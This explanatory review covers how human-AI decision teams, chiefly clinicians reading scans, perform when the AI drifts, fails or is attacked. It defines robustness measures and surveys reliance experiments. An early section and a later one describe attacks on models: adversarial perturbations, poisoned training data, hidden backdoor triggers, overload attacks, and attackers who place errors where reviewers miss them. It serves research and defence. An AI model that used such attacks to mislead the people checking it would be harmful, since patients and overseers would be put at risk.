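# How well human-AI teams perform when the AI fails or is attacked

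## Human-AI teams and why their robustness is a separate question

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system whose combined work produces a single decision or result. A radiologist who reads a scan with a program's suggestion is part of such a team, as is a content moderator who reviews posts that a filter has flagged. Team performance is the quality of the joint result, including how often the diagnosis is right, how long it takes, and how much harm the errors do. Team robustness is how little that performance falls when a stated fault or attack affects an AI that had been working normally. Good performance does not guarantee good robustness, or the reverse. Researchers have measured team performance in hundreds of experiments but have paid much less attention to robustness.

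A clinician checking a scan for cancer may use an AI that highlights regions resembling a tumour and attaches a probability. Only the clinician can make the diagnosis, after looking at both the image and the highlights. This arrangement seems to help somewhat. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and put clinicians' sensitivity (the share of real cancers they detect) at 0.66 without AI and 0.79 with it. Their specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they correctly clear) rose from 0.82 to 0.87. The overall difference was not statistically significant.

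### Who decides

*DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of team by who has the last word and whether one partner monitors or instructs the other. In passport control, a person supervises a computer. Automated gates check documents and faces, and refer doubtful travellers to an officer. With antivirus software and driving-safety systems, the computer supervises the person. When someone flies a drone by remote control, the person controls the computer. In a warehouse where software directs workers to the items they must pick, the computer controls the people.

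The team's arrangement determines where a person could catch an AI failure. A border officer sees only the travellers the gate refers to her, so she never sees a forged passport that the gate accepts. The clinician has a better chance of catching an error because she looks at every image herself and can disagree with the AI. Tag and colleagues concentrate on teams like hers, in which a person makes the final decision and the AI supports it. They do so because an organisation can add computing power far more easily than it can add people.

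### Faults and hostile input

A fault is a failure of the AI that nobody intended. With the scans, the AI may give a wrong output, such as a highlight on a harmless cyst. It may also miss a case and leave a tumour unmarked, which is harder for the clinician to notice because there is no mark to examine. Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy that occurs when the images stop resembling the ones used to train the model, for example because the hospital has bought a new scanner or begun to serve a different population. In an outage, the program stops or becomes too slow to use, and everyone can see it. Misplaced confidence is subtler. For example, the AI may assign a probability of 98% to a class of findings on which it is right 70% of the time.

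Hostile input is anything an attacker places in the data, the AI's output or the workflow to damage the team's result. Attacks differ mainly in the stage at which the attacker interferes.

- Altered inputs, which researchers call adversarial examples, come in while the model is in use. The attacker adds a small perturbation to an image, typically too faint for a person to see, and the model's prediction changes drastically.
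- Poisoning happens earlier. The attacker corrupts a small part of the training data, for instance by contributing to a crowdsourced dataset or by leaving bad samples where automated collectors will find them, and the model's predictions get worse on any input.
- A hidden trigger, or backdoor, needs access to training too, but the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Early triggers were fixed shapes in an image; later ones include invisible noise and physical objects.
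- Overload attacks leave the model's accuracy alone and exhaust its resources instead. Tag and colleagues describe a demonstration by Shumailov and co-workers that raised the response time of Microsoft Azure's translator from one millisecond to six seconds. They extend the idea to people, with floods of unclear cases that the AI passes on to the person.

A fault and an attack can look identical to a clinician, since either can produce the same false highlight. But faults occur where the model happens to be weak, while an attacker may be able to choose the patient, the moment and the direction of the error, and to repeat whatever worked. A team's record with ordinary faults is therefore a doubtful guide to how it would perform under attack. Tag and colleagues add that researchers have studied attacks on models extensively, but typically without a person working alongside the model.

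### Trust and reliance

Whether a bad output reaches the patient depends on what the clinician does with it. Researchers distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, which studies usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person adopts, checks or overrides the output. A clinician can distrust the AI and still follow it at the end of a long shift. Overreliance means adopting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

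The usual measures do not separate these cases well. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians working with AI. Eighteen measured what clinicians did, mostly by how often they agreed with the AI or changed their decision after seeing its advice. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 scans, each with a yes-or-no answer, and two clinicians both agree with it 90 times. One rejects exactly the ten wrong outputs and gets all 100 scans right. The other accepts those ten, rejects ten correct ones, and gets 80 right. Their agreement rates are the same, and their answers on a trust questionnaire might be too.

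To tell such clinicians apart, researchers have to identify which outputs were wrong and report those cases separately. Two of the 45 studies measured agreement with incorrect advice as a separate outcome. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together, which makes it difficult to say why a given team did well or badly. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept a recommendation only when it deserves acceptance, instead of trying to raise trust in all cases.

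### The baseline on normal days

Measuring how much a human-AI team's performance drops when the AI fails or is attacked requires knowing how well the team performs normally. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports each comparison as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

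Teams did better than people alone, by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever partner, human or AI, was better alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). So on the outcomes the experimenters measured, an organisation would on average have done better to use only the stronger partner.

These are averages, not success rates, and the results behind them vary enormously. Much of that variation remains unexplained, but part of it is associated with whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, which researchers call synergy or complementarity. When the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and co-workers that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy constant across different tasks. The AI scored 73% both at sorting photographs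 of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% on the birds, and the team reached 90%. On the reviews, people scored 55% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize, plausibly, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

Scan reading is a decision task, in which people choose among fixed options. In such tasks, teams performed 0.27 worse than the better partner. In creation tasks such as writing, they performed 0.19 better, but this gain was not statistically different from zero. More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person, so the estimate applies almost only to teams like the clinician's.

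*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which might have meant that the loss was fading. A later meta-analysis gives little support to that. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) covers only generative AI, and AI agents carried out its search, screening and extraction of numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, teams scored 0.35 lower (0.18 to 0.52) than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and they warn that their agents may have missed studies or misread designs. The direction of the loss is more reliable than its exact size, because it matches the earlier result on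 an almost entirely different set of studies.

Reviews limited to medicine have similar findings. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely achieves full complementarity. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians working with language models did not always outperform the models alone.

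The design of these experiments is a serious reason not to read too much into their results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, coded how each experiment worked in the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment had a single session, no practice, a median of 30 trials and no feedback on whether an answer had been right. Only ten of the 74 papers gave feedback in at least some conditions. Results were 0.34 higher with feedback than without it, but the interval ran from -0.01 to 0.69 and no experiment had varied feedback deliberately, so the evidence that feedback helps is tentative. The description of the experiments is solid, though, and it matters for robustness because participants who never learn the right answer can notice a failing AI only by checking the cases on their own, and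 30 trials leave little time to do that.

These averages don't determine how a team performs when its AI fails or is attacked. In the hotel review study, the team scored 69% with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Participants could have reached that score by copying the AI on most reviews or by weighing each suggestion against the text. If the AI's accuracy dropped to 40%, the accuracy of participants who copied it would fall too, while those who weighed its suggestions would reject more of the bad ones and might land nearer the 55% that people scored alone. The teams that improve most on unaided people are also a concern. In the 2024 analysis, the gain over people alone was largest, at 0.74, where the AI was the stronger partner, and the people in those teams have the least skill of their own to fall back on.

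Han Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that human-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone on cases unlike its training data, where one might hope people would help. Their study, which *Confirmation bias* cites, covered three challenging tasks.

### Why researchers called robustness neglected

Tag and colleagues wrote in 2022 that research on human-AI collaboration had focused on explainability, transparency and fairness, and had left robustness largely unexplored. They gave no count to support this and were introducing their own attack, so the remark is best read as an informed impression.

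Later reviews allow a partial check of Tag and colleagues' complaint, at least for medicine. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues found 140 studies up to October 2025. Most were on diagnostic interpretation, and they defined effectiveness inconsistently. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 19 examined explanations, and 13 separated the results on correct advice from those on incorrect advice. Explanations did get more attention, but the complaint of neglect looks overstated for wrong outputs, the plainest kind of fault.

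That claim has better support for attacks. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, tried to measure how much of the research on adversarial examples deals with people. They started with 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025, taken from a public list maintained by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained at least one of 15 words such as "human", "trust", "behavior" or "confidence". This loose filter left 5,719 papers, more than 60% of the list. They then wrote short descriptions of six human-related themes and used a language model to convert the descriptions and abstracts into vectors. A paper passed if the cosine similarity between its abstract and a description, a measure of closeness in meaning, reached 0.4. They checked the remaining papers by hand and judged that nine, about one in a thousand of the original list, engaged meaningfully with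 human factors. Four concerned trust, three ethics and social implications, and two how people perceive the perturbations. None were listed under decision-making, usability or humans in the loop.

The count can miss many studies. Carlini's list covers only papers on the preprint server arXiv, and medical researchers often publish elsewhere. A study of "radiologists" or "readers" can fail the keyword filter if its abstract contains none of the 15 words, and whether a paper passes the 0.4 threshold depends on how its abstract is phrased. Fan and colleagues cite a 2021 study in *Nature Communications* by Zhou and co-workers that tested both human readers and a diagnostic AI on adversarial images, but their table has zeros in every column for 2021. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Lu and co-workers on attacks that reduce people's trust in an AI adviser, but the decision-making column is empty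 for 2023 too.

The denominator also makes the contrast look larger than it is. Much of the adversarial literature is about the mathematics of models, where nobody would expect a human participant, so a modest body of work on teams could still be a tiny share of the whole. The count is becoming outdated too. It includes only 646 papers for 2025, against 2,717 for 2024, and the list stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

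## What it means for a team to be robust

Suppose a clinician reads a batch of scans with an AI, and each scan either shows a cancer or does not. Her final decisions will usually be better on the scans where the AI is right than on those where it is wrong. The team's accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

T = A·c + (1 − A)·w

T is the share of final decisions that are right, c is that share when the AI is right, and w is that share when the AI is wrong. A is the AI's own accuracy. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) express the same relation as the sum of the correct recommendations a person follows and the wrong ones the person overrides. In a yes-or-no task, w is the rate at which people override wrong advice. With more options, w can be lower than that rate, because a person can reject one wrong answer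 and pick another.

### A worked example

Suppose the clinician scores 80% alone, c is 0.95 and w is 0.40. These numbers are invented, but the value of w is plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants correctly overrode 40.0% of wrong advice given without an explanation.

On a normal day, the AI is right on 90 of 100 scans. The clinician correctly reads 85.5 of those 90 on average and 4 of the other 10, so the team scores 89.5%. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and the AI's accuracy drops to 50%. The clinician now correctly reads 47.5 of the 50 scans with correct advice and 20 of the 50 with wrong advice, so the team scores 67.5%.

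| AI's accuracy | Team's accuracy | Against the person alone (80%) | Against the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | +9.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 80% | 84.0% | +4.0 points | +4.0 points |
| 70% | 78.5% | −1.5 points | +8.5 points |
| 50% | 67.5% | −12.5 points | +17.5 points |

The formula can also be written as T = w + A·(c − w), where c − w is the slope. Here the slope is 0.55, so the team loses 0.55 percentage points of accuracy for each point the AI loses. Once A drops below about 73%, the team is less accurate than the clinician alone, who scores 80%, so this clinician would do better without an AI that is right on seven scans in ten.

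*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) used a simulation to calculate similar thresholds. For a novice nurse on a complex task, the AI had to be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors under 10%, and 78% of the time to keep them under 20%. These figures are illustrative, because the data on reliance came from laypeople predicting the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity instead of estimating them. The main version of the model also assumes that a nurse who overrides the AI is always right. If nurses sometimes err on their own, the AI has to be right more often to meet the same error limits.

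### Three measures

The drop is team accuracy under normal conditions minus team accuracy under a stated fault or attack. As long as c and w stay the same, it equals the AI's loss of accuracy multiplied by (c − w), which in the example is 40 × 0.55 = 22 points. A team therefore becomes more robust if the AI loses less accuracy or if the person's results depend less on whether the AI is right. Raising w reduces that dependence without lowering the team's normal accuracy, but it is hard to raise w without affecting c. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people adopted more of the correct advice with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones, but they also kept fewer of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong.

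The gap between the team's accuracy and that of the person working alone, 12.5 points in the example, shows whether the AI has become a liability. The person's unaided accuracy must be measured on the same cases, because an average from another batch can be badly misleading. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 258 people planned trips with an AI's help. On the tasks where the AI misled them, their final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the experiment, but their accuracy before they saw any advice had varied in much the same way. Complex tasks appeared to make people more vulnerable to bad advice, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after Liu adjusted for people's first answers. Averaged over all six versions, bad advice lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 45.7%.

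The worst case is the lowest team accuracy over a set of conditions that the researcher states in advance. If the set contains a normal day, a scanner change that cuts the AI's accuracy to 70%, and another that cuts it to 50%, the worst case is 67.5%. Without a stated set the measure means little, because someone can always imagine a worse fault. But if c and w are fixed, this team's accuracy can't fall below 40%, the value of w, even if the AI is wrong on every scan. An outage needs separate treatment because the AI gives no answer, right or wrong, and the team's accuracy is that of the person working alone.

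The three measures can rank teams differently. A team that falls from 95% to 82% loses 13 points and one that falls from 81% to 78% loses only 3, but most hospitals would still want the team that ends at 82%.

### From reliance to c and w

The formula doesn't explain why c and w have the values they do. One way to find out is to ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice, then let them revise it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this procedure:

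- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) looks at cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) looks at cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the correct answer.

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. If a clinician decides there is no cancer, the AI predicts the same, and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between a person who made an error because they followed the AI's advice and a person who would have made it anyway.

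That exclusion means RAIR and RSR do not give team accuracy by themselves. They have to be combined with how good the person's first answers were. Write h₁ for the accuracy of first answers where the AI is right, and h₀ for their accuracy where it is wrong. If people keep every answer that the AI agrees with, then in a yes-or-no task:

c = h₁ + (1 − h₁)·RAIR

w = h₀·RSR

The clinician in the example fits these equations if her first answers are right 80% of the time in both groups, her RAIR is 0.75 and her RSR is 0.50. Under the second equation, even someone who never gives in to bad advice (an RSR of 1) has a w of only h₀, because resisting the AI cannot supply an answer she didn't have. Making people more sceptical can therefore raise w only as far as h₀, and raising h₀ itself takes more skill.

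Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain advice, RSR was 72% and RAIR 30%, so people mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was right. Their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. The researchers had chosen reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, which gave them enough wrong advice to study. In ordinary use the AI was right 86% of the time, so the 53.9% doesn't show how accurate people would be with its advice there.

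Studies define "overreliance" differently, so comparing them takes care. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used RAIR and nine used RSR. Another ten took what they call the traditional view, which ignores the person's first answer and counts any wrong final decision after wrong advice as overreliance. The overreliance rate is then 1 − w, which is 60% for the clinician. By Schemmer and colleagues' measure, she gives up a correct answer 50% of the time.

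### The errors clinicians make

A study in *Nature Communications* asked clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with and without an AI that explained its diagnoses. *False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler, 2024), a comment on that study, describes three kinds of error. In a false conflict error, a correct clinician gives in to a wrong AI. In a true conflict error, a wrong clinician overrides a correct AI. In a false confirmation error, both are wrong, and the AI's agreement seems to confirm the clinician's mistake.

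Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in their reply to that comment, added the true confirmation error, in which the clinician and the AI are both right but the clinician switches to a wrong answer. They also insisted on counting the four ways the clinician can end up right. A later study of lung cancer, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, used the same eight cases. The counts for the 109 clinicians in the skin cancer study were as follows.

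| AI | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis | Name of the case | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Correct true confirmation | 795 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | True confirmation error | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct true conflict | 199 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | True conflict error | 160 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct false conflict | 82 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | False conflict error | 64 |
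| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correct false confirmation | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | False confirmation error | 131 |

The AI was correct in 80% of cases (A = 0.80). The team was correct in 82% of cases when the AI was correct (c = 0.82, from the four rows with a correct AI) and in 34% when it was wrong (w = 0.34, from the four rows with a wrong AI). Overall, the team was correct in 73% of cases, compared with 66% for the clinicians' first diagnoses.

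A w of 0.34 makes overreliance on the AI look more serious than it was. Of the 195 wrong final diagnoses that accompanied wrong advice, 131 were false confirmation errors, where the clinician had already been wrong. In the other 64, the clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis. Clinicians also changed 19 wrong diagnoses to correct ones despite wrong advice, so the net loss was 45 correct diagnoses out of 296, or 15 percentage points. *AI and XAI second opinion* (2025) argues that false confirmation is likely to be pervasive in clinical practice, and recommends that physicians decide before they consult the AI. This would at least show whether a hospital's clinicians are abandoning correct diagnoses or having wrong ones confirmed.

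Rosenbacke and colleagues had claimed that the best clinicians lose accuracy when they use the AI, and Wies and colleagues confirmed it. The 15 best made 26 errors in 205 diagnoses without the AI and 38 with it, while the 20 weakest went from 145 errors in 272 diagnoses to 99. Some of both changes is probably regression to the mean, because the best clinicians contributed only about 14 diagnoses each, few enough for a lucky run to put someone in the top group. Still, the same AI can make one person more accurate than they are alone and another less accurate, and an average over the whole staff would hide that.

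These counts may also include changes of diagnosis that the advice didn't cause. The clinicians gave their diagnoses with and without AI at least two weeks apart, and people who look at the same mole twice will sometimes change their minds without any help. This may account for part of the 58 true confirmation errors. Wies and colleagues suggest unrealistic explanations as a possible cause, but we can't separate the two causes from the counts alone.

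### Four neighbouring ideas

Model robustness is how little A, the AI's own accuracy, falls when its inputs change or someone tampers with them. Team robustness concerns T, so a team can be fairly robust even with a fragile model if the person catches most of the model's errors.

Reliability is how consistently a system works under ordinary conditions. The AI in the example is fairly reliable at 90%, but no one could predict from this figure alone that a new scanner will halve the value of its advice.

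In the worked example, the team is more accurate than either partner alone, which is called complementarity, only when the AI's accuracy is between about 73% and 89%. The team's lead over the better partner is largest, at 4 percentage points, when the AI is right on 80% of scans. When the AI is right on 90%, the team does worse than the AI alone, because for every hundred scans the clinician corrects 4 of the AI's errors but introduces errors on 4.5 scans that the AI had right. A fault that lowers the AI's accuracy from 90% to 80% therefore creates complementarity even though it makes the team less accurate.

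Schoeffer and colleagues prove limits on how much a person can improve on an AI in yes-or-no tasks. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who follows fewer than 80% of its recommendations cannot beat it, however well she picks the ones to override. For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is 40%. People who cannot tell good advice from bad never beat the AI on average, at any level of reliance. For them, c and w add up to 1, while the clinician's add up to 1.35. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if it produces complementarity. That is a sensible goal when the AI is working normally, but a team can meet it and still perform very badly when the AI has a fault.

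Recovery is the return of team performance towards normal. Two teams that both fall to 67.5% have the same drop, even if one recovers after ten scans and the other never does. To reflect both depth and duration in one score, Liu averages the shortfall from normal performance over the whole observation period. This suits a fault that lasts long enough for people to react, but not a single wrong output on one patient, where there is no recovery to measure.

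### Hard cases for the definition

The drop has to be reported beside the gain on normal days, which is 9.5 points in the worked example. If a clinician ignores her AI completely, her c and w are both 0.80, the slope is zero, and no fault in the AI can affect her. Judged by the drop alone, hers is the most robust team possible, but the AI contributes nothing to it. A milder version of this occurred in an experiment on judging art that Liu reanalysed, where the people who did best when the AI misled them tended to do worse when its advice was right (a correlation of −0.42). A measure of performance under bad advice alone would make those people look the most resilient.

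A more robust model can also produce a less robust team. Suppose engineers improve the AI so that the new scanner lowers its accuracy to 60% instead of 50%. The clinician hears about the improvement and checks less. She now follows nearly all correct advice, so c rises to 0.99, but she catches only one wrong output in ten, so w falls to 0.10. On normal days the team's accuracy rises slightly, to 90.1%. With the new scanner it is 63.4%, down from 67.5% with the weaker model. Whether people relax in this way is an empirical question, but testing the model alone would not detect it.

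Accuracy also doesn't measure how long the work takes. A clinician who suspects a fault in the AI might reread every scan and take three times as long, which could keep her accuracy at 89.5%. If she normally reads 30 scans an hour, she now reads 10, and the number she gets right falls from about 27 an hour to 9. Patients further down the list wait longer. Team performance therefore includes time and harm as well as accuracy.

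*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) puts mistakes and time on one scale. Online workers played a game in which they sorted objects with an AI's advice. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also ask for a guaranteed correct answer, which earned nothing and represented the time needed to do the job oneself. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, accepting everything earns zero on average, and so does checking everything, so players could make money only by learning when to check. A score like this penalises both a team that carelessly accepts wrong advice and one that copes with a fault by doing all the work by hand, but someone has to decide how bad a missed cancer is relative to an hour's delay.

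### Where the formula breaks

For any set of finished cases, the formula gives the team's accuracy exactly. But it can be wrong when someone measures c and w on normal days and uses them to predict the team's accuracy when the AI fails or is attacked.

People may notice that the AI is failing and change how they use it. If the clinician becomes wary after a few odd highlights, c might drop to 0.90 and w rise to 0.65, and the team would score 77.5% instead of 67.5%. People adjust to an AI's accuracy, but perhaps not by much. In the data that Tajima used, participants who heard that an AI was 60% accurate agreed with it about 75% of the time, and those who heard 95% agreed about 82% of the time. And if the clinician stays wary after the fault is fixed, the team loses the benefit of good advice.

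People's knowledge of an AI can also go out of date. In a game that Bansal and colleagues designed, the AI always erred on a recognisable kind of object, such as blue squares, and players learned to check those. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the new version erred on different objects, teams did worse than they would have with the old one. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who trusts her AI's predictions for elderly patients, until an update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% but moves its errors to exactly those patients. Assuming she follows all correct advice and catches none of the new errors, the update does harm if she used to catch more than 60% of the old ones, even though A has gone up and nothing has broken in the usual sense.

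Faults also cluster on hard cases. In the skin cancer study, the clinicians' first diagnoses were right 70% of the time where the AI was right and 49% of the time where it was wrong. If we ignore this difference and use their overall accuracy of 66%, the formula puts the break-even point, below which the clinicians would do better without the AI, at an AI accuracy of 67%. But if the AI gets worse because it sees more difficult moles, the clinicians' unaided accuracy also drops, and the break-even point falls to about 57%. A fault unrelated to difficulty, such as software that attaches results to the wrong images, would affect easy cases as well, so clinicians would know the right answer more often and w would probably be higher than 0.34.

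An attacker can concentrate errors where people are least likely to catch them. Suppose the clinician's average w of 0.40 covers two groups of scans. On 40% of scans, the AI's errors are obvious and she catches 85% of them. On the other 60%, they are subtle and she catches 10%. An attacker who can flip the AI's output on 40 scans out of 100 will choose subtle ones. The AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, as it did with the new scanner, but the team now scores 55.5% instead of 67.5%. An average w measured on ordinary faults therefore sets no lower limit on the team's accuracy under attack. If the attacker can find cases that no person reviews, w is zero for those cases, as it is for every forged passport that an automated border gate accepts.

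## When the AI gives wrong advice

Researchers can measure w, a person's accuracy when the AI is wrong, by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Many of these experiments use medical cases in which a biopsy or the patient's later course has already established the right answer. If everyone gets advice, some of it right and some wrong, the results give the slope, c − w, but they don't show whether people would have done better without AI. Showing that requires a comparison with people working unaided on the same cases.

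### Nurses and misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) summarises an experiment the three researchers had published in *npj Digital Medicine*. In it, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

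Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Some had no help from the AI, while others also saw its percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, its annotations marking the relevant data, or both. Morey and colleagues could therefore compare misleading help with no help.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives rounder figures for the same experiment, 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse.

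Morey and colleagues do not define the percentages in their summary, but a fall of more than 100% may refer to the gap between participants' average ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients. This gap can fall by more than 100% because it can become negative, whereas accuracy stops at zero. Suppose a nurse working alone gives emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others 4, a gap of 3 points. If misleading predictions change those averages to 4.0 and 4.6, the gap becomes −0.6 points, a fall of 120%. On this reading, participants with the worst predictions rated non-emergency patients higher than emergency patients, which fits the report by Morey and colleagues that these participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

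Misleading predictions hurt performance more than good ones helped. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the tool would stop helping on average once somewhere between 31% and 41% of predictions were misleading. A hospital should want a much lower share, because this average counts a missed emergency the same as an unnecessary visit.

The nurses easily handled some cases on their own that the algorithm struggled with, but they got these cases wrong when shown a misleading prediction. They therefore did not compensate for the AI's errors, as one might have expected them to. Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than the percentage.

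Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that lack of effort was not the cause. That conclusion is less certain than the main result, because someone who barely looked at the vital signs would also fail to recognise a wrong prediction.

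The study had many participants but only ten cases, so the figures for the most misleading predictions must depend on a few patients. Other patients could give a larger or smaller loss. The 12 licensed nurses are also too few to show how experienced staff would perform.

### Joint Activity Testing

The experiment follows a procedure called Joint Activity Testing. The tester first assembles increasingly difficult, realistic cases, including some on which the AI performs badly. People from the relevant profession then work through the cases with and without the AI. The tester scores the joint performance of person and AI at each level of AI performance and looks for the point where joint performance collapses.

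c and w only cover advice that is either right or wrong, but a percentage can be wrong by different amounts. For a patient about to collapse, a prediction of 40% is bad, and a prediction of 3% is much worse. Joint Activity Testing gives a curve instead of two points, so it can distinguish a team that declines steadily as the AI's errors get worse from one that copes with mild errors and then fails suddenly.

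The method grew out of a 2020 paper by Morey and co-workers on "extensibility plots". By 2021 the laboratory had used it in four domains, according to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing*. Most of its studies had 20 to 30 participants. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm and takes considerable expertise. They also warn developers against simply patching each failure a test reveals, since every test misses some failures and a patch can create new ones. They would rather use the results to help people recognise and recover from failures nobody predicted.

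### Missed cancers and false alarms

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs four times, at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. For each image, the radiologist said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists believed they were testing real programs, but a member of the research team had chosen every result. The supposed AI was right on 78 images and wrong on 12, labeling four cancers normal and eight cancer-free images abnormal.

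On the four cancers that the AI called normal, the radiologists missed 2.7% when they worked alone and 20.7% to 33.0% in the three sessions with AI. On the eight false alarms, they recommended unnecessary follow-up 51.4% of the time alone and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with AI. The 51.4% rate suggests that these eight images already looked suspicious, and the AI made an existing error more common. On the missed cancers, the AI led radiologists to make an error they had rarely made alone. When the AI was correct, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it.

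Bernstein and colleagues also tested whether radiologists responded differently to the AI when others could later see that they had disagreed with it. In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. When they expected deletion, unnecessary follow-ups on the eight false alarms fell from 86.0% to 80.5% (p = 0.03). Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 26.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI on the record feels legally safer than contradicting it. That is plausible, and it would mean that some overreliance comes from wanting to avoid blame. But the evidence is weak because the study had only five radiologists and made several comparisons.

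When the AI drew a box around each suspicious region, the share of cancers that radiologists missed fell from 33.0% to 20.7% (p = 0.04). The four cancers that the AI missed had no boxes, because it called those images normal. Bernstein and colleagues propose that boxes on other images left the radiologists more effort for the images without boxes. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

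This pilot study was small. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had guessed that the study was about his or her behaviour, which left five radiologists and 20 readings of missed cancers per session. The 95% interval around the 33.0% is 21.5% to 46.9%. All six radiologists were among the paper's nine authors, although they learned of the deception only after the last session.

An older mammogram experiment by Alberdi and co-workers, cited by Bernstein and colleagues, had a similar result. It used separate groups of readers with and without detection software. When the software had missed a cancer, readers without the software recognised it 46% of the time, compared with 21% for readers with the software.

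### Whether experience protects

If people follow wrong advice because they lack skill of their own, experienced people should follow it less. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that was presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the share of mammograms that radiologists at each level of experience graded correctly.

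| Experience | AI right (c) | AI wrong (w) | Slope (c − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.60 |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.37 |

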